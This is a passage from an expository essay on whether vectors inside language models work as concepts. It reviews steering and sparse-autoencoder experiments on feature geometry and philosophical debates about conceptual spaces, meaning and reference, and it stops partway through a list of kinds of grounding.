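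Needing an unusually strong intervention is another warning sign. Feucht and colleagues could also change the answers by resetting the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10, but only after making the circles ten times their usual size. They suggest that these circles alone may not be enough to override the rest of the computation. Their swaps are stronger evidence because the swapped-in activations were ones the model had produced itself.

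To show convincingly that a model uses a representation, an intervention should therefore change the answer at ordinary strength, leave unrelated behaviour alone, and have a larger effect than a change of the same size in an arbitrary direction. The clock test did well on the last point, because random movements had almost no effect on the predicted hour.

### Splitting activations into features

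Many interventions start from a concept that the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder searches for directions without being told what to look for. It is a small network that describes each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, called features. Training minimises

|x − Df|² + λ × (number of active features)

where x is the activation, the columns of D are the directions, and f lists how strongly each feature is active. The strengths cannot be negative. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second, whose weight is λ, penalises using many features.

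Suppose the activation is (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three times the first plus four times the second gives the activation exactly, and so does five times the third. The penalty favours using the third, because that takes only one feature. If the first two stood for "bank" and "river" and the third for "riverside", only the "riverside" feature would be active. A dictionary can have far more features than the activation has dimensions, because a space with many dimensions has many directions that are almost at right angles to each other.

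The penalty also affects how shapes appear. Describing the seven weekdays by the two axes of their circle would usually take two active features, while giving each day its own feature takes only one. A large enough dictionary therefore tends to split the circle into one feature per day. Neighbouring features are about 51° apart, with a cosine of about 0.62, so they form a cluster.

Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping GPT-2's features by cosine similarity into 1,000 clusters and scoring each cluster by how poorly it could be broken down into independent or mutually exclusive parts. The clusters for weekdays, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. In Mistral, the plane found this way at layer 8, without labels, worked almost as well for changing weekday answers as the plane fitted with knowledge of the calendar. It also worked when they applied it two layers earlier, where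 the fitted plane failed.

Features also form clusters on a larger scale. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied 16,000 features from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. They grouped the features once by which ones were active in the same stretches of 256 tokens and once by their directions. The two groupings agreed more than they did after shuffling, by 954 standard deviations, so chance doesn't explain the agreement. But the agreement was far from perfect, with adjusted mutual information that stayed below 0.3.

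The largest groups were features for code and mathematics and features for other English text. With three groups, the English features split into those for short messages and dialogue and those for scientific papers. These groups correspond to kinds of document, much like the broad topics that dominate word2vec's statistics. Features that are active together point in similar directions, just as words that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings.

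The researchers also looked for parallelograms like the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", and at first found mostly noise. One cause was a direction for word length, which pulled "Switzerland" away from shorter names. When they removed such directions from a set of known word pairs, countries and capitals lined up much better. But the method keeps the directions that best separate the given relations, so some improvement was guaranteed.

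### Directions, regions and curves

A concept such as "animal" has many members, and a single direction may not cover them all. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of finding such concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) in four current models.

Each method proposes a shape in the space of activations, which may be a line through the origin, a flat region with its own centre, or a curve. The test draws random points from that shape and mixes them into the model's activations while the model answers an unrelated request. If the shape represents animals, the answers should mention many different kinds of animals. Another language model gives a score from 0 to 2, which also reflects fluency and whether the answer still addresses the request.

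These are some of the scores for days of the week:

| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| Curve through the days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Flat region with its own centre | 1.79 | 1.78 | 1.70 |
| Autoencoder features | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Single direction | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |

Regions with their own centre clearly beat single directions, and the curve did about as well as the regions or better. The curve needs members that come in an order, so it cannot be used for animals. No method consistently beat asking for the concept. Steered answers that expressed the concept more strongly also tended to follow the request less closely.

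Much of the regions' advantage came from the centre, the average activation for the concept. On the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, the best region scored 1.59 over all the concepts, compared with 1.39 for points scattered in every direction around the same centre and 0.99 for autoencoder features. Steering that model can therefore succeed without identifying the directions in which animals differ from one another. The scattered points did much worse in the other three models, where the directions evidently matter more. The autoencoder's features had no such centre, and the regions also did worse without one, so the gap in scores is weaker evidence against the features themselves than it appears.

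Two other results bear on whether these regions work like concepts. Regions built from static embeddings steered less well than regions from the middle layers, so the layers add useful information about the category. And for Gemma-3-1B, the regions led the model to write dozens of animals that were not among the examples used to find the region, which a list of the examples could not do. But mentioning an animal is an easy test, and passing it doesn't show that moving an activation into the region makes the model treat a thing as an animal, for instance by concluding that it breathes.

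### Shared arrangements

A concept might also consist partly of its relations to distant concepts, as boiling water is related to 100 °C. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models arrange related domains in parallel. For Gemma 2 2B, they built steering vectors for 18 water words, such as "slush", "icy water" and "steam", and for temperatures in degrees. No text used to build the vectors contained both a water word and a numerical temperature.

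They then compared differences within each domain. The step from icy to boiling water corresponds to the step from 1 to 100 °C, and the step from cold to hot water corresponds to the step from 8 to 55 °C. If the two water steps are especially similar, the two temperature steps should be too. Over 49 steps, the rank correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.62. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the correlation averaged 0.31 and exceeded 0.41 in only 5 per cent of shuffles.

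The matching steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.07, so the two domains don't share a direction for "warmer". "Boiling water" and "100 °C" also shared none of their 20 most active autoencoder features. Looking for a shared direction or feature would have missed the relation.

The same method found parallels between argument and war ("criticise" and "attack"), ideas and food ("comprehend" and "digest"), and importance and size, even though the researchers had kept metaphorical uses out of the texts. Two models with 32 billion parameters gave similar results. But only 2 of 10 pairs of professions, such as medicine and law, matched better than chance, perhaps because the professions were already too similar.

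Many of the temperature vectors steered poorly, so they may not represent their temperatures well. The result for ideas and food at one layer was no longer significant when the researchers left out one pair that didn't steer. Shuffling also destroys the order from cold to hot, so for water the test may detect only that both domains form an ordered scale. In that case, years and temperatures might match just as well. That explanation doesn't fit argument and war, which have no such order.

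Cowley and colleagues suggest that parallel arrangements let a model compare distant domains with little computation, but they have not shown that any model does so. An intervention could test this by moving the representation of "icy water" towards that of "boiling water". If this changed the temperature the model gave for the water, and a random movement of the same size did not, the model would be using the relation.

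## Argument: whether a position in a space can be a concept

Interventions can show that a model uses a position in its space, but not whether a position is the right sort of thing to be a concept. Philosophers were debating that question before word2vec existed. Participants in the debate often confuse a space in which each point is a thing, such as a particular robin, with one in which each point is a word or a text.

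### Clusters of things and clusters of words

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, imagines a space with a dimension for every property a thing can have, including its mass, its volume and each letter of its DNA. A robin that weighs 70 grams sits at 70 on the mass axis. Robins form a tight cluster, with sparrows and pigeons nearby and penguins and ostriches farther out. On this view, the clusters exist before anyone names them, and people form the category "bird" by observing these clusters. A definition such as "feathered flying things" only has to direct a listener to the right cluster, so the fact that penguins don't fly is no serious objection to it.

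The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors has a more formal version, the theory of conceptual spaces. Scholz (2025), in *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World*, gives the usual recipe for building one:

1. Ask people how similar various pairs of things are, for example patches of colour.
2. Have a program place the patches so that the distances between them match the judgements as closely as possible.
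3. Choose the number of dimensions that gives the best fit.
4. Work out what the axes stand for. For colour they are hue, which runs round a circle, saturation and brightness.

A concept is a region of this space. Gärdenfors holds that natural concepts are convex, so if two shades are both green, every shade between them is green too. Assigning each point to the concept whose most typical example is nearest produces convex regions. If typical yellow has a hue of 60° and typical green a hue of 120°, the border lies at 90°, and a leaf with a hue of 100° is green.

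Someone who has the concept "green" has a rule for classifying things, and can apply it to a leaf that nobody has ever described. A word embedding space, such as word2vec's, has no such rule, because the leaf itself has no position in it. The word "green" does have a position, close to "red" and "blue", because writers use colour words in similar ways. A cluster that contains "robin", "sparrow" and "penguin" is a list of bird names, and it wouldn't help someone who had never seen a bird to pick out the birds in a garden. That would require a way to get from things to positions in the space, which CLIP provides by placing pictures and captions in a single space.

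The two kinds of space can still have similar shapes, because people write about the properties of things. According to Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, similarity judgements for colours from the language model GPT-3 reproduced the circle found in people's judgements. A model can therefore learn much of the arrangement of colours from text, even if nothing in the arrangement connects "green" to leaves.

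### Similarity instead of sameness

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that positions in a space could solve an old problem about meaning. If what people mean by "water" depends on what they believe about water, then no two people mean exactly the same thing by it, because no two people share all their beliefs. This conclusion could be avoided if only some of those beliefs were part of the word's meaning, but many philosophers doubt that anyone can separate them from the rest.

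Churchland's answer was that two people's meanings need only be similar. In his state-space semantics, a brain represents something by the activity of a group of neurons, and the activity levels serve as coordinates. His simplified example places faces in three dimensions, though he thought the real space for faces had at least twenty. On this view, two people whose positions for "water" are close together mean nearly the same thing by the word, and nobody has to say which beliefs determine its meaning.

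Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, reply that similarity can't explain what philosophers want meaning to explain, including when a sentence is true. "Nixon is dead" is true only if Nixon is dead. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but it doesn't make the sentence true. Similarity doesn't guarantee even rough truth, since dogs are similar to cats but it isn't roughly true that dogs are cats.

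This is a good objection to using distance alone. A region with a border avoids it, since "the leaf is green" can be true exactly when the leaf lies inside the green region. But two people agree on which sentences are true only if their borders match, so the problem of sameness comes back.

Fodor and Lepore also point out that things are always similar in some respect, and it can matter which. Someone who wants a diamond doesn't therefore want an imitation, even though it is made to look like a diamond. A landscape with a tiger in it may look much like one without. Cosine similarity doesn't distinguish between respects because it combines them all in one number. That is how a wasp could be the tiger's nearest neighbour in the earlier example, although it is much smaller.

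Their argument about combination is less convincing. They take a sentence about a leopard on a mat. Part of its meaning resembles that of "cat", since both animals are felines. Part also resembles something in a sentence about an explosion, since leopards and explosions are both dangerous. Yet "cat" isn't similar to anything in the explosion sentence. They conclude that similarity isn't preserved when words combine into sentences. But the example changes the basis of comparison from being feline to being dangerous. In a space with one fixed measure, similarity can be preserved. If the vector for a phrase is the sum of its words' vectors, replacing "leopard" with "cat" moves the phrase's vector by exactly the distance between the two words' vectors.

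Their last objection is that something must justify the choice of axes and give each axis its meaning. A space for comparing faces by appearance needs axes such as nose width, and would give the wrong answers if one axis were the weight of the face's owner. If the nose axis gets its meaning from a position in another space, the same question arises there. If it gets its meaning because wide noses cause high values on it, then the concept of a dog could get its meaning from dogs in the same way, and the space would be unnecessary.

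### Comparing one mind's space with another's

Two people's spaces may also have different axes. In one of Fodor and Lepore's examples, one person knows how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara, while another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has an axis that the second's lacks, so the distance between their concepts of Nebraska is undefined.

Churchland thought that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell had solved this problem, and he called their work a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. They trained small neural networks on the same task, with different numbers of units and different ways of coding the inputs. For each network, they measured the distances between its responses to the various inputs, then compared these distances across networks. This method, which is the idea behind representational similarity analysis, does not require the networks to share axes. They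 found that the responses were arranged similarly in the different networks.

Fodor and Lepore have two replies, one of which is a counterexample. Suppose one person places rocks on axes for hardness, colour and weight. Another person agrees about where rocks fall on those axes, but also has an axis for how alive things are, and thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. The first space fits inside the second, yet the two people have very different concepts of a rock.

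The counterexample counts against fitting one space inside another, but not against comparing distances. In a version with invented coordinates and no colour, both people place a rock at (9, 8) on hardness and weight, a brick at (9, 6) and a turtle at (7, 4). The second person also scores them on being alive, giving the rock 9, the brick 0 and the turtle 8.

| Pair | First person's distance | Second person's distance |
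|---|---|---|
| rock, brick | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| rock, turtle | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| brick, turtle | 2.8 | 8.5 |

For the first person, the rock's nearest neighbour is the brick, and for the second it is the turtle. Laakso and Cottrell's method would therefore correctly show a disagreement.

The other reply is stronger. The axes of Churchland's space are neurons, and a position is given by how active each neuron is. The axes of a space of meanings would be properties, such as being hard or alive. Fodor and Lepore argue that finding the same shape in two brains shows that their brain states match, but that nobody has shown that matching brain states have matching contents. They add that the effect of a pattern depends on the rest of the brain. If activity in certain neurons makes a small animal flee, the same neurons may have nothing to do with fleeing when they are part of a larger brain, even if they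 are wired to one another in the same way.

This is logically correct, as the earlier example of animals arranged identically by size and by danger shows. But Laakso and Cottrell also knew that the points they compared had the same causes, because they had given the networks the same inputs. When two systems respond to the same things and arrange their responses in the same way, shared content is a reasonable explanation, though not the only possible one. The evidence is weaker for two language models, whose only common inputs are words, and researchers have found only partial agreement between such models.

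### Spaces whose axes need no labels

Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, ask which of these objections apply to word embeddings. The objection about axes mostly doesn't apply, because Fodor and Lepore had in mind axes that stand for properties like being blue, while the axes of a learned embedding stand for nothing in particular. Rotating the space changes the coordinates but not the distances or cosines. On this view, a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, and one can compare a word's nearest neighbours even between spaces with different numbers of dimensions.

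This view has its own difficulty, which philosophers call the instability objection. If the meaning of each word depends on its relations to all the others, then any change alters every meaning, and no two speakers ever mean the same thing. To test how much really changes, Grindrod and colleagues counted co-occurrences in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words, then added an Ernest Hemingway short story of just under 1,500 words.

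Stein uses "glass" twice, and Hemingway uses it five times in a story set in a café. The nearest neighbours of "glass" changed from "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" to "saucer", "waiter" and "table". Stein uses "know" 1,405 times and Hemingway uses it three times. It kept the same nine neighbours in the same order, although nearly all the cosine similarities changed slightly.

They repeated the test with word2vec on 143 million words of Wikipedia, to which they added 21 million words from an encyclopedia of philosophy. The word "can" kept all ten of its nearest neighbours, and only two swapped places. Even "atomism" kept seven of its ten, although it occurs only nine times in the Wikipedia text and 662 times in the encyclopedia.

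So a new text doesn't upset the whole system. But these pairs of spaces had most of their text in common, and two speakers differ by more than this because each has heard things the other hasn't. Training on separate bodies of text is a harder test, and the results are worse, as Antoniak and Mimno's three lists of neighbours for "marijuana" show. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that communication succeeds by degrees, so they can accept such cases. For example, someone who says yes to peas and is then served marrowfat peas, which they dislike, has understood the cook fairly well but not perfectly.

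If the axes have no labels and only the relations among the points matter, nothing in the numbers identifies one cluster as being about birds and another as being about fish. The objection about truth also remains, since a list of neighbours doesn't specify what a word is true of.

### Meaning from the part a vector plays

Piantadosi and colleagues hold that a concept is a point in a space with perhaps thousands or millions of dimensions, and that its meaning comes from how a larger computation uses it.

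Their model for this is the way computers handle fractions. A computer that has only whole numbers can store a fraction as a pair, such as (1, 2) for a half, and add two pairs by the rule

(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd)

Under the rule for adding fractions, (1, 2) + (1, 3) = (5, 6), just as a half plus a third is five sixths. Under a different rule, which adds the first numbers and the second numbers separately, the answer would be (2, 5), and (1, 2) might mean one step east and two steps north. The pair (1, 2) stands for a half only because of the operations that the computer applies to it. Philosophers call this kind of meaning conceptual role, and Piantadosi and colleagues think many human concepts have it. People know what a postage stamp is largely through its relations to letters, payment and delivery. Whether such relations can also determine what a word refers to is a separate dispute.

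Critics of neural networks have long said that lists of numbers can't represent structure. Adding up the vectors of "the dog bit the snake" gives the same result as adding up those of "the snake bit the dog". Piantadosi and colleagues answer with binding, an operation that combines two vectors into one in a way that a program can later undo. Their example is a record of the states where US presidents were born. Here it is with made-up vectors of four entries:

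- Washington = (1, 1, 1, −1)
- Johnson = (−1, −1, 1, −1)
- Virginia = (1, −1, 1, −1)
- Texas = (1, 1, −1, −1)

Multiplying a president's vector by a state's vector, entry by entry, binds the president to the state. Washington and Virginia give (1, −1, 1, 1), and Johnson and Texas give (−1, −1, −1, 1). Adding the two results stores both facts in one vector, (0, −2, 0, 2).

We can find where Johnson was born by dividing this vector by Johnson's, which is the same as multiplying because Johnson's entries are all 1 or −1. The result is (0, 2, 0, −2). Its dot product is 4 with Texas and 0 with Virginia, so the answer is Texas. In the snake and dog example, binding each animal to a vector for "biter" or "bitten" would give the two sentences different vectors.

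In a larger system the vectors are usually random, and each stored fact adds some noise to the answers. With 1,000 entries in each vector and ten facts, the right state scores about 1,000 and a wrong one about 0, give or take 100. The method works well as long as the vectors are nearly at right angles, as random vectors are in many dimensions.

Binding can store several pairs of items in one vector, but retrieving them reliably requires the vectors for different items to be nearly orthogonal. Learned embeddings instead give related items similar vectors, which is what makes them useful. Suppose one vector stores the pairs Washington–Virginia and Johnson–Texas, using vectors with 1,000 entries of +1 or −1. If the vectors for Washington and Johnson agreed in 90 per cent of their entries, their cosine would be 0.8, and a query for Johnson would score Texas at about 1,000 and Virginia at about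 800. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between similarity and binding. They suggest that each task might use its own transformed version of a shared concept vector, but how to do this remains an open problem.

The claim that concepts are vectors also may not rule out much. Vectors with suitable operations can encode lists, trees, logic and computer programs, so they can encode a thesaurus too. The claim is a bit like saying that novels are strings of letters. Most of the theory's content is in the operations, which differ between systems.

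A language model can use its vectors to handle categories that have no entry in a thesaurus or any other reference work. Piantadosi and colleagues asked one what to give someone to celebrate publishing a book, and its suggestions included a personalised pen, artwork of the cover and literary jewellery. People also put such categories together only when they need them. The trial was informal, but the result fits the view that a phrase can get a vector that works like a word's.

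### What people do with words

Lake and Murphy argue in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* (2021) that a word's meaning is a pointer into what a person knows about the world. If Marjorie says she can't stay for the reception because of her dog, Fred, her listener understands that someone has to go home to feed him and let him out, even though she mentioned neither. The word "dog" gives access to this knowledge, and also to knowledge of what dogs look like, which people use to recognise them.

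Lake and Murphy list five things that an account of word meaning has to explain, which a family dinner can illustrate:

- describing what one sees ("That knife is dirty")
- choosing words to suit a goal, as when someone who wants to spread butter asks for a butter knife
- carrying out a request, by fetching a knife and not a spoon
- understanding new combinations of words, such as "apartment dog"
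- changing one's beliefs because of what somebody says, for example that forks go on the left

They accept that embeddings capture similarity fairly well. The neighbours of "dog" in latent semantic analysis included "barked", "leash" and "kennel", while those in a newer model from the word2vec family included "puppy", "canine" and "beagle". Taking context into account also helps. In BERT, the contextual embedding of "bank" in "She swims toward the bank" had a cosine of 0.74 with "shore" and 0.48 with "treasury". In a sentence about her depositing something at the bank, the cosine was 0.51 with "shore" and 0.55 with "treasury".

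Knowing how similar a word's meaning is to others is not enough to use the word. An early map of mammals, made from people's similarity judgements, arranged them mainly by size and by how predatory they are. Knowing that a sheep is a medium-sized animal that others hunt doesn't let anyone tell a sheep from a goat. A longer vector holds more information, but that doesn't answer Lake and Murphy, who object to the kind of information it holds. Moving "bank" closer to "shore" selects the right sense but doesn't show that the model knows what a river bank is.

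Lake and Murphy's evidence comes from models released by 2019. Newer systems can describe pictures and carry out instructions, and Piantadosi and colleagues mention models that act on spoken or written requests inside simulated rooms. So the objection no longer shows that machines lack the five abilities on the list, though it does show that a table of word vectors can't provide them alone. But all five are abilities of a whole system, and a person also needs eyes and hands, as well as a concept of a knife, to fetch one. A vector could still serve as a concept in such a system if the system connects it to perception and action. Lake and Murphy agree with Piantadosi and colleagues that a concept's connections matter, but they disagree about whether connections to other concepts are enough.

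### Natural latents

In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell ask how two minds could attach a word to the same cluster of things. They start from the fact that children learn a word from a few examples, sometimes only one. If a child's view of a scene contains a million bits of information, and any rule for sorting such scenes could be the meaning of a word, then picking out one rule would take 2^1,000,000 bits, far more than any child gets. Children must therefore have a short list of candidate meanings before they hear the word, and that list could consist of clusters they have already noticed.

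Two people also need to have noticed the same clusters. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this has to happen. A latent is something that a mind infers and doesn't observe directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Take two distant parts of a gas that has settled down. The temperature meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once someone knows the temperature, the details of one part reveal nothing more about the other.
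- Redundancy: either part is enough to work out the temperature.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets both conditions. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two parts, Alice's latent is natural, and Bob's meets at least the mediation condition. Then Bob's latent determines Alice's. This is because the two parts are independent once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, yet the value of Alice's latent worked out from one part must always equal the value worked out from the other. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Alice's latent has a single value for each value of Bob's. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and Alice and Bob have the same concept in different forms.

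No weaker condition would guarantee that Alice's latent follows from Bob's. Bob might use the full details of one part of the gas as his latent, which trivially meets the mediation condition. Alice's latent then follows from his only if it can be worked out from that part alone, and the same goes for the other part. The proofs also cover small errors, in which case one latent nearly determines the other.

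In the 2024 essay, a clustering program sorted about 150 iris flowers by the length and width of their petals and sepals, in two runs from different starting points. A flower's cluster label carried about 1.57 bits of information, roughly the amount needed to pick one of three equal-sized groups. Given the label from one run, only 0.22 bits of uncertainty remained about the label from the other, so the two runs produced nearly the same clusters. The test is modest because both runs used the same program and the same flowers. The program also assumes that the measurements are independent within each cluster, so the mediation condition held by design, not because of anything about irises.

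Bird categories show how demanding the conditions are. Feathers or a beak may be enough to identify a bird, which satisfies redundancy. But once someone knows that an animal is a bird, its feathers still help predict its beak, because a duck's feathers come with a duck's bill. "Bird" therefore fails the mediation condition, and a finer category such as "mallard" does better, although people have words for both. Critics have raised the same problem about a child who hears "dog" while looking at the family pet, since the word could mean that one animal, all dogs or all animals. Wentworth and Lorell have no answer to this yet.

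Other critics doubt that a theory of clusters in the world can explain most of the vocabulary. The meaning of "behind" depends on a point of view, "contaminate" depends on what someone wants to keep clean, and "butterfingers" depends on a joke about butter. Some of these words may require only a mind that can see, rather than a specifically human one, because artificial vision systems also learn to detect edges and textures. Words that express human values are harder for the theory to explain, since a mind with different values might have no use for the categories they name.

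Wentworth and Lorell list several gaps in their own account. A natural latent doesn't always exist. Alice and Bob must already agree on how to divide what they observe into parts, and Wentworth hopes to base this agreement on a shared sense of which things are close together in space and time. The essay only sketches how to get from there to ordinary words. In that sketch, a noun like "teacup" stands for a cluster of shapes and a verb phrase like "free fall" stands for a cluster of movements.

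The theorem also applies only to things that both minds make predictions about. A person and a language model trained only on text both make predictions about words, but only the person makes predictions about physical objects such as teacups. If the two parts are halves of an article, a reader can recover mostly the article's subject from either half, much like the broad topics that dominate word2vec's statistics. For a model trained only on text, the theorem could at best guarantee that the model and a person agree about what the text contains.

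## Argument: whether relations among words can fix what words refer to

A model trained only on text predicts only words, so we need an explanation of how any of its vectors could be about birds. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised an early version of this problem in 1990, with a thought experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) retell in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains one unknown string with other unknown strings, so looking words up only leads to more words. Harnad was writing about software that manipulates symbols by rules, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that replacing symbols with vectors doesn't obviously solve the problem.

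This is the strongest form of the thesaurus reading. If someone replaced every word in a list of neighbours with a number, the distances would stay the same, but nobody could tell which number stood for "robin".

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the same point with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers on neighbouring islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both people itself.

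Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now give plausible answers to questions like that, so this part of the argument has not held up. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, the islanders never notice the switch, yet the octopus's messages still seem to have meaning only for the people reading them. Good answers can't refute this version, because the octopus's skill with the word "coconut" would not help it pick out a coconut from a pile of objects.

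### Two worlds with the same text

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, tries to turn this intuition into a proof:

1. In a simplified language, each word stands for one concept and each concept has one word. The concepts and the relations among them influence how probable each next word is.
2. Imagine a second community, for example of intelligent ants, whose world is so different from ours that the two share no concepts.
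3. The ants could happen to have as many concepts as we do, and therefore as many words. Their next-word probabilities could also happen to be nearly the same as ours.
4. Spelling is a matter of convention, so the ants could use the same spellings as we do.

A model trained on our text would then be the same as one trained on the ants' text, so nothing in it would determine whether "cherry" stood for a fruit or for something in the life of ants. Nissani concludes that a model's words have no connection to concepts and that models cannot understand what they write.

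The weak point is step 3, which Nissani supports with the truism that whatever exists is possible. Our next-word probabilities exist, so they are possible, but it doesn't follow that they are possible for a community that shares none of our concepts. The same reasoning would imply that the record of a chess match could have come from people playing a completely different game. But their game would have to allow the same moves in the same situations, so it would be chess with other pieces.

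In Nissani's own model, concepts influence the probabilities, so we can't choose the two independently. The ants' "eight" would have to be related to their "three" and "five" as ours is, in thousands of written sums, and it is hard to see how anything but a number word could be. If "elephant" meant teapot, "heavier" or "mouse" might also have to change its meaning to keep "an elephant is heavier than a mouse" true, which would affect every other sentence containing that word. Nissani gives no example of a complete reinterpretation that works.

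In a less drastic example, the people of a world that was the exact mirror image of ours would write the same books, but their "left" would refer to the side we call right. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, discuss another, the philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is made of XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, writers on the two planets could have written identical texts, although "water" referred to different liquids. So text doesn't always settle what a word refers to. But these worlds have nearly the same structure as ours, so they don't show that a model's words have no connection to concepts.

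An experiment with colours gives some idea of how much text leaves undecided about what words refer to. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes how Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples of colour codes with their names, such as (255, 165, 0) for orange. The examples came from one part of the colour range and the test codes from another. The right name was among the model's top three answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the examples paired codes and names at random. When the researchers rotated the whole range, which gave every name a wrong code but kept the relations among the colours, the model scored 36 per cent.

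The model could therefore use either assignment of names to codes, which is a small version of Nissani's ambiguity. But 60 examples were enough to shift it towards one of them, and they would have helped much less if the model had not already encoded how the colours were related. The codes are also text, so they only stand in for colours.

Nissani argues that the problem does not apply to people because they learn concepts along with words. But a similar argument applies to what people learn through their senses. Someone on Earth and someone on Twin Earth could have had the same experiences, and neither could tell which liquid was in their rivers. If that were enough to stop a word from referring to anything, nobody would have referred to anything by "water" before chemists analysed it.

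People's senses rule out many more interpretations of words than text does, and anyone who has eaten cherries knows that "cherry" doesn't refer to ants. A model trained on both pictures and text has some of this evidence too. But most people know about quarks and ancient cities only from what others have said or written, so they too have many words for things they have never encountered.

### Meaning without reference

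Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, accept that the octopus can't pick out a coconut, but argue that this doesn't make its words meaningless. Many meaningful words and phrases don't refer to any object. Nobody can point to justice, and a perpetual motion machine cannot exist. There is no king of San Francisco, but people can still discuss where in the city he would live.

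Even with ordinary objects, someone can know some examples without knowing what the word means. Piantadosi and Hill imagine postage stamps made of glass, stamps larger than a house, and stamps that consist of a scent left by intelligent ants. We would still recognise these as stamps, because they would keep the same conceptual role in paying for and delivering letters. On this view, reference is an optional part of a concept's role.

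They argue that a model could learn such roles from text because people's concepts shape what people write. Astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity causes them, and a model may be able to infer concepts from sentences in a similar way. The octopus would then have much of the concept of a coconut, but not the part about what coconuts look like.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that meaning is only reference, but it doesn't solve the problem of the dictionary. Knowing that stamps go on letters helps someone find the stamps only if they can already find the letters. If no word is linked to anything outside the system, the relations among the words can't supply the first link.

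*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) raises the same difficulty for "and", which should be an easy case because it doesn't refer to an object. Two rules seem to fix its role. From two statements, we can infer the statement that joins them with "and", and from the joined statement, we can infer either part. But an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages without making statements.

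The circuit can even fit two different words. Suppose it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the circuit computes "and". If 1 stands for false and 0 for true, the output is false only when both inputs are false, so it computes "or". Which reading is right depends on what the circuit is connected to, such as an alarm that sounds when the output is 1, and the pattern inside the circuit doesn't determine it.

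### Reference inherited from other speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen think a model's words can refer to things the model has had no contact with. Suppose some ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a logic student, reads the same sentence online and sends it to a friend. The sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the result. The ants' trail isn't about anybody, but Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano.

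Luke's beliefs can't explain this, because the only thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel, not Peano. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the history of the name connects him to Peano, because speakers and writers have passed the name on since people first used it for Peano. Philosophers call this view externalism, because it makes reference depend on facts outside the speaker's mind. Similarly, a person who can't tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to refer to elms, because other people know the difference.

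The words in a model's training text have the same kind of history. One reply to Nissani is therefore that even if the model couldn't tell our world from the ants', its "cherry" comes from people who were writing about cherries. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model counts as part of the community that uses them. They find the usual reasons for excluding models unconvincing, but they don't claim to have proved that models' words refer.

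One such reason is that inheriting a name requires an intention. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* quotes the philosopher Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism, who held that anyone picking up a name must intend to use it for the same person. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention must be minimal, since many speakers couldn't describe it, and that nobody has clearly shown that models lack it.

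Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects that this condition is too easy to meet. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same link to its training text as a good one. This is a serious objection to treating inherited reference as understanding. But Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the words refer, leaving open whether the model itself refers to anything.

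Inherited reference also doesn't help decide between the thesaurus reading and the concept reading. The word "robin" in a printed thesaurus has the right history too, and it refers to robins. So the view can explain why a model's output isn't like the ants' trail, but it doesn't show that anything inside the model works like a concept.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a name in an AI system refers to the main source of the information the system has stored under it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model has only one vector for "Muhammad", although millions of people have that name. On Cappelen and Dever's proposal, if most of the information stored under the name came from texts about the boxer Muhammad Ali, a chatbot telling another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a problem for static embeddings, but a contextual embedding can differ depending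 on which Muhammad the conversation is about.

### Links to the world through training

Coelho Mollo and Millière make a stronger claim, that a model's internal states can themselves be about the world. They first separate five things that researchers call grounding:

- referential: a link between a representation and the thing it stands for
- sensorimotor: a link to stored sights, sounds or movements
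- relational: links to other words
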